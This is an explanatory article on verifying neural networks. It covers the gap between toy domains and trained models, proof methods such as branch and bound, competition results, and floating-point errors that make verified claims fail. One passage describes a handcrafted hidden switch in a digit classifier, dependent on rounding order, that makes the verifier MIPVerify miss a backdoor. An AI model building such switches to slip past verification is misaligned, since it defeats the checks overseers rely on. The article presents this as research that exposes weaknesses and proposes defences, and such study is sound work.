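# Why verification methods that work in toy domains often fail on learned models

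## What is being verified, and what makes a domain a toy

Verifying a neural network means establishing what it does, how it does it, or what it aims at. The methods range from mathematical proofs to tools that read a network's internal numbers. Researchers usually try a new method first in a toy domain, a setting simple enough that they know the right answer in advance, such as a small game or a network somebody built by hand. Many methods that do well there do worse on learned models, which are networks whose weights come from training, and some can't be scored on them at all.

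### What a neural network is

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, built as a stack of layers. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the outputs a score for each animal the photograph could show. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation on that input. A popular choice of function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

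Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives two tiny networks with the same wiring: two inputs, three ReLU units in the middle, one output. One of them computes

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y).

The last two terms always add up to y, and the first term adds the difference whenever x is larger. So the network outputs the larger of its two inputs, exactly, for every pair of numbers. The other network computes

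0.24·ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x + 1.13y) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y) + 0.07.

For some pairs of inputs, the model's output is close to the larger number. It outputs 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. When the last pair is swapped, so that x is 93 and y is 4, the output is 96.55. For −5 and −3 it outputs 0.07, although the larger number is −3. Few people would guess either of these last two results from a glance at the weights.

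Bollig does not say where the untidy weights came from, but training tends to produce weights like these. Training starts from random weights. A computer then runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts every weight slightly to make them less wrong, repeating these steps many thousands or millions of times. Nobody decides what a given unit is for. Camburu (2020) writes in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that such systems learn tasks from raw data without anyone hard-coding knowledge of the task.

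This is why nobody can look up a trained network's algorithm. The program that runs the network consists of instructions to multiply and add, which could be the same for a network that sorts photographs and one that approves loans. Everything specific to the task is in the weights. The architecture doesn't determine the algorithm either, as Bollig's pair shows. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about designs that mirror a known algorithm, where the computation still depends on the architecture and the learned weights together. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 passage in which Elhage and colleagues compare studying a network's insides to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison is apt, except that a trained network never had source code.

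### Three kinds of question

Formal verification checks whether a network satisfies a property for every input. The property must be written as a precise specification, usually of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". Bollig's examples include robustness (small changes to an image don't change its label) and fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision). *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats verification as a search for an input that meets the input condition but whose output violates the desired property. The property holds if no such input exists. Any such input is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once.

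The untidy network above gives an example of each. The pair (−5, −3) refutes the claim that the output is the larger input. We can prove that the output is never below 0.07, because ReLU units never output negative numbers and the network multiplies their outputs by positive weights before adding 0.07. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them, and is a small instance of what the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls abstraction-based verification.

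A correct answer to a verification question is a proof or a counterexample, and the weights and the specification together determine which. This is true of both trained and handmade networks. But finding the answer is hard for a large network, and so is writing the specification in the first place. Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network.

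Interpretability research tries to explain how a network computes its answer, but what counts as a correct explanation is less settled. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the more exact standards. It treats an explanation as a readable program whose steps match the stages of the network, along with translations from activations into the program's symbols and back. The explanation must pass four checks. First, when the network and the program run side by side from the start, their states should agree after every stage. Second, a single program step that starts from the network's own state should produce the network's next state. Third, replacing the network's opening stages with the matching program steps should not change the final output. Fourth, replacing one stage alone should not change the output either.

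The side-by-side checks are needed because errors add up across steps. If an explanation has ten steps and each is right on 99% of inputs, the single-step checks guarantee only that the whole chain is right on at least 90%. All four checks also allow a small error rate on inputs drawn from a stated source, so an explanation that passes them, unlike a formal proof, guarantees nothing about unusual inputs.

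*AlgZoo*, a 2026 collection of very small networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, uses a different standard, treating an explanation as an estimate of the network's performance derived from its weights rather than from trial runs. Camburu shows that the right answer may not be unique even when the model is a short list of handwritten rules. One of her models scores what a beer review says about taste. It gives "Tastes good, refreshing" 0.6, and would still give 0.6 if either adjective were deleted. One family of methods looks for the smallest set of words that suffices, and here there are two. Another divides credit among all the words, giving 0.4 to "Tastes" and 0.1 to each adjective. Both descriptions are true, so a method that gives one will score lower on a test that treats the other as the ground truth.

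Researchers disagree about how far anyone can answer the question for a large network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay offered as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that most individual units in modern networks are legible. From a preliminary audit of one language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of its units, by one way of counting, have a single main job. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The two figures measure different things. Someone can know what a unit responds to without knowing how thousands of units combine to produce an answer, and the checks of Palumbo and colleagues require knowing how they combine.

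Goal detection means finding out what a network is trying to bring about. It applies mostly to agents, which are networks whose outputs are actions in some environment. According to ARC, machine-learning systems can behave in goal-directed ways, but it is hard to understand or control what they are "trying" to do. A goal here is an outcome that the agent's actions tend to produce across a range of situations, including some where another candidate goal would call for different actions. An agent can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything.

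Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching a green door, and the green door is in the east wall of every training room. "Go to the green door" and "go east" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. A correct account of the agent's goal has to predict what it does when the green door is in the west wall, and watching it in more rooms with the door in the east wall won't show that.

### Why methods need a known answer

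Scoring a method requires ground truth, an independently known answer. A plausible output is a poor substitute, as saliency maps show. A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to mark the parts that mattered most to a network's decision. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, erasing everything the networks had learned. Many of the saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a routine that finds outlines in an image without using the network at all. People had found the maps convincing because they highlighted outlines, which people also notice.

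That experiment needed no ground truth, but it can only show that a method fails. A method whose maps do change with the weights may still be wrong about what the weights do. To show that a method is right, researchers need to know what it should have found, and for ordinary trained networks they generally do not. Some instead assume that an accurate network works in a sensible way. For instance, they assume that a network that correctly predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural must be relying on the subject of the sentence. Camburu objects that networks often get right answers from accidental patterns in the data. A method that faithfully reported such a pattern would then get a lower score for doing so.

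Camburu's own remedy was to use a trained network whose workings are partly known by construction. The network rates beer reviews in two stages: a selector picks out some words, and a predictor sees only those words. The discarded words can still affect the rating if the selector has learned to encode information about them in its choice of words. To guard against this, Camburu kept only reviews where running the selector again on the chosen words left the choice unchanged. This check removed 72% of the aroma reviews. She also required at least one chosen word whose removal noticeably changed the rating. On the remaining aroma reviews, the explanation method LIME ranked a discarded word as the most important in 14.79% of cases, compared with 12.95% for L2X and 4.24% for KernelSHAP. These results are evidence about a network trained on real text, but the test is limited. It catches a method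 that points at the wrong words, but does not test whether the method correctly explains how the predictor uses the right ones.

### Four kinds of toy

Most researchers get their ground truth from a toy domain instead. The four common kinds of toy domain differ in what the researcher knows.

A person or a compiler writes the weights of a *handcrafted network* to carry out a known algorithm. Bollig's exact maximum is an example. The designer knows what every unit is for, so we can mark each line of an explanation right or wrong.

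With *synthetic data*, researchers generate examples using their own rule and then train a network on them. They know which features determine the answer, but not how the network uses those features or whether it has found a shortcut they overlooked. Camburu warns that even a very large network may learn a simpler function from an artificial task than it would from real data, which makes it easier to explain.

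Researchers also don't know in advance which algorithm a *small network trained on a known task* will use. Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be made true. Computer scientists have long had efficient methods for this problem, called 2-SAT, but the network's method was closer to brute force. Its early layers parse the formula into clauses, and its later layers evaluate it under different assignments of true and false. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the network has room for this. The team knew from the task what the outputs should be, but they still had to discover the method. Even networks with dozens to hundreds of weights are "remarkably challenging to fully interpret", according to Hilton's talk *Miniature mathematical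 mysteries* (2026).

The last kind is a *trained agent in a small world with a stated reward*, such as a maze or a simple game. The researcher knows the rules of the world and the reward used in training. But the agent's goal may differ from that reward, so scoring a goal detector against the reward can be misleading. In the green door example, training rewarded the agent for reaching the door, but the agent may have learned to go east.

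Only the handcrafted network was not trained. In the other three cases the toy is a learned model, so "toy" and "learned" are not opposites. A model is learned if its weights came from training, but whether a domain is a toy depends on how much researchers know about it beforehand. AlgZoo includes both trained and handwritten networks. Its smallest network for one task has ten trained weights and errs on about one in 13,000 inputs. After studying it, ARC wrote a second set of weights by hand for the same architecture, and that version never errs.

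### What can change between the toy and the target

When a method works on a toy and then fails on the network someone wants to check, several things have usually changed at once. Three terms help distinguish these changes, but we have to look at the cases to tell which one contributes most to the failure.

The *provenance gap* is the difference between structure that someone designed into a system and structure that training produced. An electrician who learned the trade in new houses, where every wire follows the plan, meets a similar gap in an old house that six owners have rewired. The lights work in both houses, but in the old one a single cable may feed the cooker and half the landing, and nobody recorded why.

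*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or models people test a method on and those they use it on. Camburu retells a well-known medical case in which neural networks were much better than older techniques at predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the hospital records the networks learned from, patients with a history of asthma died less often, because doctors knew they were at higher risk and treated them sooner. If doctors used the predictions to decide whom to treat first, asthmatics would have to wait, and would no longer get the early care that had made the predictions accurate on the old records. A goal detector tested only on agents from one small game could fail in a similar way when used on other agents.

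*Capacity* is how many different functions a network can represent, and it grows with the network's size. A ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its sum through, so each added unit can double the number of combinations. The three units in Bollig's networks allow at most eight combinations, while a hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A method that checks every combination becomes impractical well before a network reaches that size.

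Intuitions from small cases can also fail in larger ones. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of the bell curve, where most of the probability lies near the middle. In hundreds of dimensions, almost all of the same distribution's probability lies in a thin shell at a distance from the centre.

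## Safety proofs from collision-avoidance networks to image classifiers

Formal verification fails on learned models when the proof search doesn't finish or when it proves a property of little interest. Leaving aside rounding errors in computer arithmetic, it doesn't give plausible wrong answers as a saliency map can. The field's best-known early success largely avoided both unfinished searches and uninteresting proofs.

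### The aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers built an explicit mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, in which they weighed the risk of a collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. They solved the model by computer and stored the best advice for each situation in a lookup table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified flight hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it. Together, the networks fit in under three megabytes.

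Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

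Collision-avoidance networks are learned models, but they are unusually convenient to verify. Every input is a named physical quantity, so an engineer can write "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn" as a few inequalities. The lookup table that the networks approximate also gives a reference answer.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of this kind with a program of the same name. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 or 20 hidden units. Two of the properties require that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested, one in about eight hours of computing and the other in about three and a half. Another property requires a good score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex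 proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved four properties that each concern a single network, taking between 5 and 50 hours, but did not finish a fifth.

The last two of the ten properties turned out to be false. One required a particular network to output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" in certain conditions. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input where the network violated this property and disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain it. The other required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The team judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to advise a turn after the danger has passed. In this case the specification was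 wrong, but a verifier can't determine whether a failure comes from the network or the specification.

### How the proofs work

Consider a network with one input x and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The network computes the size of x without its sign, so the claim is true and the largest possible output is 1.

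The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a range of possible values for each layer in turn. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound, meaning that it includes every value the network can reach, but it is too loose to prove the claim. The sum never reaches 2, because the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't track that both units depend on the same x.

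Splitting into cases recovers that fact. If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

A unit is undecided when its sum is positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others. A network with n undecided units has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ if all 300 units of an aircraft network are undecided.

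Linear relaxation postpones splitting by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. So ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. When we add these bounds to bound y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, the exact answer without splitting. CROWN, a standard method of this type, does the same across many layers. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes, which track shared inputs differently. They represent each quantity as a central value plus multiples of common terms that vary between −1 and 1. In this form x − x is 0, whereas intervals give a range from −2 to 2.

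The straight lines usually leave a gap between the maximum they can prove and the true one. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) has a true maximum of 0.5 on the same range of x, but the best straight lines for the two units only prove that it is at most 0.75. Relaxation alone therefore cannot prove that it never exceeds 0.6.

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. It relaxes first, splits one undecided unit if the bound is too weak, and relaxes again in each half. Here we split on the sign of x. When x is at most 0, both units output 0, so the difference is 0. When x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x exactly. The second always outputs at least half its sum, which is x − 0.5, so the difference is at most 0.5. This proves the claim with two cases instead of four, because the second unit didn't need splitting. On a large network, such savings can determine whether a proof takes seconds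 or too long to be practical.

Reluplex reduces the number of cases differently, by extending the simplex method, a classic algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats each unit's sum and output as separate numbers, allows them to be inconsistent temporarily, and repairs the mismatches as it searches. It splits a unit only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues often observed that splitting about a tenth of the units settled all the others. Even so, the 110-hour proof needed about 1.5 million splits.

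They also proved that the difficulty is fundamental, by showing that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each naming three conditions of which at least one must hold. If a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. The network adds up these values for all the clauses, and a few extra units force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. Asking whether the total can reach the number of clauses is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for every verification question would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT, and for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in all cases. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

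But this theorem is about the worst case, and the hard networks in its proof are handcrafted. It doesn't establish how hard trained networks are to verify.

### The state of the art in 2026

In the annual competition VNN-COMP, teams submit verification tools, and the organisers run them on hardware of equal cost. The tools face the same problems, each consisting of one network, one property and a time limit. They earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer.

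*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool called α,β-CROWN won that year's competition. It won again in 2026. The tool runs linear relaxation and branch and bound on graphics processors, and adjusts the slopes of the relaxation's lines to tighten the bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools for the latest round. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

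In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. That figure makes the field look slightly better than it is, because 1,080 of the questions concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants). Results on individual benchmarks are more informative. The table gives the best tool's result on five of them, taken from Ladner and colleagues. It omits one disputable entry for the vision transformers.

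| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| 3-SAT puzzles written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

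Unsolved questions include timeouts, crashes and answers of "unknown", which the scoring treats alike.

The aircraft networks are no longer a challenge. Three tools solved all 186 questions, including the property that Reluplex never finished, within the limit of 116 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN typically needed about two seconds. Much of this success comes from branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that relaxes but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

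VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition, yet α,β-CROWN solved every question about it. Fifteen took between 9 and 26 seconds, and the other three took between 1,050 and 1,103 seconds, close to the limit. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but α,β-CROWN left at least 77 of their 200 questions unsolved after 100 seconds each.

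So difficulty depends less on the parameter count than on how many units the allowed input changes leave undecided and how well straight lines fit the network's operations. Some of the VGG questions allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most units decided. Transformers use attention, which multiplies activations by one another and passes the results through a curved function called softmax, and straight lines fit these operations less well than they fit a ReLU. For the transformers and TinyImageNet, the proposers removed images that simple relaxation could handle, so the success rates would be higher on a random sample.

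Another benchmark, Relusplitter, shows that how hard a network is to verify does not depend only on the function it computes. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that more of its units are undecided while every output stays the same. A property that held before still holds, but it is harder to prove.

The handcrafted 3-SAT networks have known answers and come from the same construction that proves verification hard in general. Four tools solved all 100 of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the puzzles have at most 100 variables and modern solvers can handle many much larger ones. But it does mean that a tool can have a perfect record on networks built to be difficult and still get stuck on a small trained network.

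The table omits ACT, a tool that reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions at about a second each. Those proofs may be correct, but nothing in the competition confirms them. The benchmark's proposers had removed images for which an attack could find a counterexample, so the benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof. Elsewhere in the main track, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

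### An attempt on language models

The competition's largest network is small compared with current language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16, and the other has 355 million. The team knows of no earlier end-to-end verification of a transformer, even at the smaller size.

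Zhang and colleagues' method applies to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each word draws on the others. A model stores each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. A typical question is whether a head still gives its greatest weight to the same word when every number in every embedding may shift slightly. The answer depends on products of quantities that all vary with the input, which ordinary relaxation handles badly. The method uses an extended form of zonotope that represents such products exactly. In the second layer of the smaller GPT-2, it was the only method in the comparison that certified more than 40% of cases.

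On the larger model, verification certified 41.1% of cases and took about 2,700 seconds per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so more than half of the properties that looked true went unproved.

Even the certified results are not strictly proofs. Beyond the first layer, the method approximates the network by a linear function, estimates the approximation error from samples, and applies a safety factor. The team found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a sample can miss the worst input. The permitted shifts are also tiny. At the sizes the team used for calibration, they are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement word, so the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence.

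The certificates can still reveal differences between heads that reading one input at a time would miss. Earlier researchers had labelled two heads in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated words. Under a very small shift, one head provably kept its target in all 60 test sentences, and the other in only one. The bounds for the first layer involve no sampling, so the 60-sentence result is a proof about a learned language model, though a narrow one.

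### What should the proof say?

Faster tools don't help researchers choose a property to verify. Since nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, researchers usually verify local robustness instead. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every input whose values each differ from the corresponding values of x by at most δ. For a photograph, a δ of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 255 steps.

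Local robustness matters because changes too small to notice can make an ordinary classifier mislabel an image it had right, and an attacker can search for such changes. A proof of local robustness rules out all of them within the box, including those no attack has found.

A proof that a label stays the same when each number in an image changes by at most two steps reveals very little about new photographs, because even two pictures of the same dog, taken a second apart, will almost always differ by more than that somewhere. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, and a box of this size covers less than one part in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of all possible inputs. Most of those inputs are meaningless noise, so the fraction exaggerates the problem, but proofs about ten thousand test images still leave nearly every future photograph uncovered. Running the verifier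 on each new picture could show that its label is stable, but not that it is correct. A network that labels everything "dog" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves the label stable.

Several groups have tried to specify broader properties, such as global robustness, which requires a network to be stable around every input. Katz and colleagues expressed it by running two copies of a network side by side on slightly different inputs, but this doubles the number of units and no longer restricts the inputs to a small region. They could verify it only for small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* addresses the same problem nine years later.

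Another approach uses a second network to describe realistic changes. In one competition benchmark, a generative model produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit and passes them to the classifier under test. Several tools settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. But these proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. The generator is also a learned model, and it has no specification to establish that these images include all the sheared digits people write. A benchmark on camera movement instead takes its images from a detailed three-dimensional scan, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

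Text raises a similar difficulty. For the sentence classifiers in the competition, researchers generated paraphrases and misspellings of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The property to be proved was that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. Some refutations may matter little, because the boxes also contain points that correspond to no sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Proposals for AI systems with guaranteed safety would need far broader specifications than any of these.

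### Training networks to be provable

Local robustness properties are often false, and faster proof search can't prove a false property. On a benchmark of road-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 robustness questions, and no tool proved any of the rest. The usual response is certified training, which changes the network instead of the verifier.

Certified training calculates bounds on the network's outputs over a small box around each training image, often with the simple interval method, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong label. This favours weights that keep the bounds tight, which makes the network robust around more images and its robustness easier to prove.

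Training networks to be easier to verify makes them less accurate. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six classifiers with recent methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For a box of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one network labelled 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. Ordinary training labels more than 95% correctly. With a box of 8/255, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 kinds of object, they were 41.2% and 27.8% with a box of only 1/255.

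Even on these six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions. Kaulen then assembled a benchmark of 60 questions weighted towards the slowest, and the best tool at the competition solved 38.

Timeouts also make the scores hard to interpret. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network labelled more images correctly, 85.4% against 83.5%, but its certified accuracy was lower, 60.3% against 66.0%. The wider network was also harder to verify, with timeouts on 14.3% of images against 6.6%. If all the unfinished proofs had succeeded, the wider network would have had the higher certified accuracy, 74.6% against 72.6%, so the published scores don't show which network is more robust.

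## Proofs about exact arithmetic and networks run in floating point

A finished proof can still be wrong about the network that people run. Most verifiers treat the network as if it computes with real numbers, which can have unlimited digits. Computers mostly run networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so nearly every operation rounds its result. The computer therefore evaluates a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

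### How rounding changes the answer

The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can store 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but not 16,777,217. A computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 therefore rounds the result back to where it started, and

(16777216 + 1) − 16777216 = 0.

The same numbers in another order give the exact answer:

(16777216 − 16777216) + 1 = 1.

A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products, and the weights don't specify the order. Graphics processors split such a sum into parts and add the parts in parallel, and software libraries differ in how they split it. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different systems.

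In an ordinary network, the differences between exact and floating-point results are tiny. They can change the predicted label only if two labels have almost equal scores or something in the network magnifies the error. Researchers have used both conditions to make verified claims fail.

### Verified claims that failed when the network ran

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for near-ties. They trained two classifiers to be robust, one on the MNIST handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they sampled 32 test images whose labels had been proved stable by MIPVerify, a verifier that in principle always ends with a proof or a counterexample. They dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, then searched the certified region for an image that the network, run in floating point, labelled differently.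 They repeated this for five standard implementations of the network's image-filtering layers, two for CPUs and three for GPUs.

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Of these, 32 came from an implementation that trades accuracy for speed. Jia and Rinard chose the brightness to make each proof as fragile as possible, so these figures don't estimate how often certificates fail on ordinary photographs. Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN, the linear relaxation method, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so it produced no false certificates for the dimmed images.

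That protection disappears if an attacker can supply the network. Jia and Rinard designed a network that CROWN certified but that violated the certified claim under all five implementations. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, added a hidden switch to a trained digit classifier. The switch depends on the order in which the computer adds certain numbers. When a small pattern appears in an image, the running network replaces its usual label with the next digit. MIPVerify missed the switch and reported that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same figure as for the original classifier, when the true figure was 100%.

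The dangerous part of this network was designed by hand. Training tends to produce weights that tolerate small changes, while a designer can make a network's behaviour depend on a single rounding step. Zombori and colleagues based a defence on this difference, randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. The original classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, and its verification results did not change. In about half of the altered networks, the switch permanently stopped working. In one where it still worked, MIPVerify now detected it on 98.3% of test images. The defence targets this particular trick, and the team expected that others were possible.

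### Proofs that allow for rounding

Some verifiers guard against their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Their bounds then contain the exact answer but may not contain the network's floating-point output. In the example above, a verifier that subtracts first gets 1 for both bounds, which is correct in exact arithmetic, but a network that adds first outputs 0.

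Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a tool that calculates with exact fractions and whose code Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. The tool uses the margin, which is the winning label's score minus a rival's, and a constant L that limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If the margin is greater than L × ε for every rival, no input within distance ε can change the label. For example, with a margin of 3 and an L of 10, the label is safe at any distance below 0.3.

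Murray found false certificates for all three image classifiers on which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated the tool, even though L usually overstates how sensitive the network is, leaving slack that might absorb rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, the certified distances in these cases were far too small to matter for recognising images, and the search was not restricted to natural images. Failures at distances large enough to matter were easier to find with 16-bit numbers, which specialised AI hardware often uses.

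Murray requires a margin large enough to also cover the worst possible rounding error, and checks that no number grows too large for the format. About 9,000 lines of machine-checked proof support the method. The method ruled out the false certificates, and certification remained practical on networks trained to be robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theory covers fully connected ReLU networks, but not yet smooth activation functions such as tanh, which introduce their own rounding errors.

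### Catching bugs in verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and bugs in them can also produce false proofs. False proofs are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every question about vision transformers, and no other tool produced a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers against known answers. Each question is whether a network is locally robust within a small box of inputs. For half the questions, the team picked a point in the box and trained the network to mislabel it while correctly labeling other points in the box that an attack might try. They then ran much stronger attacks, some with 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and discarded every planted counterexample in a box where an attack succeeded.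 This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, so a verifier that declares any of those boxes safe is wrong.

The counterexamples are hard to find because they lie just on the wrong side of a boundary between labels. In two networks the team measured, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly labelled input, in boxes that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

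Three tools failed:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for two networks that use average pooling, an operation that replaces each patch of activations with its mean. With one search strategy, each tool "proved" all ten false properties of these networks. Both relied on the same software library, which wrongly assumed that each patch starts where the previous one ends. The developers have since fixed it.
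- The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 questions about three other networks, two of them vision transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with an external solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

The 2024 version of Marabou and another tool, PyRAT, gave no false proofs, although neither could handle the vision transformers. These results are weaker evidence about the tools' soundness than a false proof would be, because the networks have at most 75 inputs and the bugs appeared in only three of the nine network designs. A mistake in an operation the benchmark lacks would go unnoticed.

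The α,β-CROWN team entered a version of SoundnessBench in the 2025 competition. The benchmark's description says that every question has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug. Yet the results published by Kaulen and colleagues list many of the questions as proved. The scoring rules allowed this because they rejected a proof only when another tool produced a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's counterexamples were designed to be hard to find. The organisers said they would explore using known answers as the ground truth in future. In the 2026 results, Ladner and colleagues mark questions from the benchmark as violated and record penalties for some tools.

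### When a counterexample counts

Finding a counterexample doesn't always settle a dispute either. In 2025 the organisers discovered that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not another, so they scored the competition twice. Under the strict rule, a counterexample had to break the property when the organisers ran it themselves. The looser rule allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

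This small change raised the number of main-track answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample from 62 to 495. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and whose "proofs" are admittedly unsound, accounted for 437 of the 495. But the count also rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 0 to 19 for NNV. Accepting more counterexamples means rejecting more proofs, so the tolerance affects both the tools that report counterexamples and those that claim proofs.

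A tolerance on the input is especially awkward because it changes which inputs the property covers. Suppose a property allows each pixel to change by at most 2/255, and a tool submits a counterexample in which one pixel changes by slightly more. The network may be stable throughout the permitted range and fail just outside it. One tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could then both count as correct.

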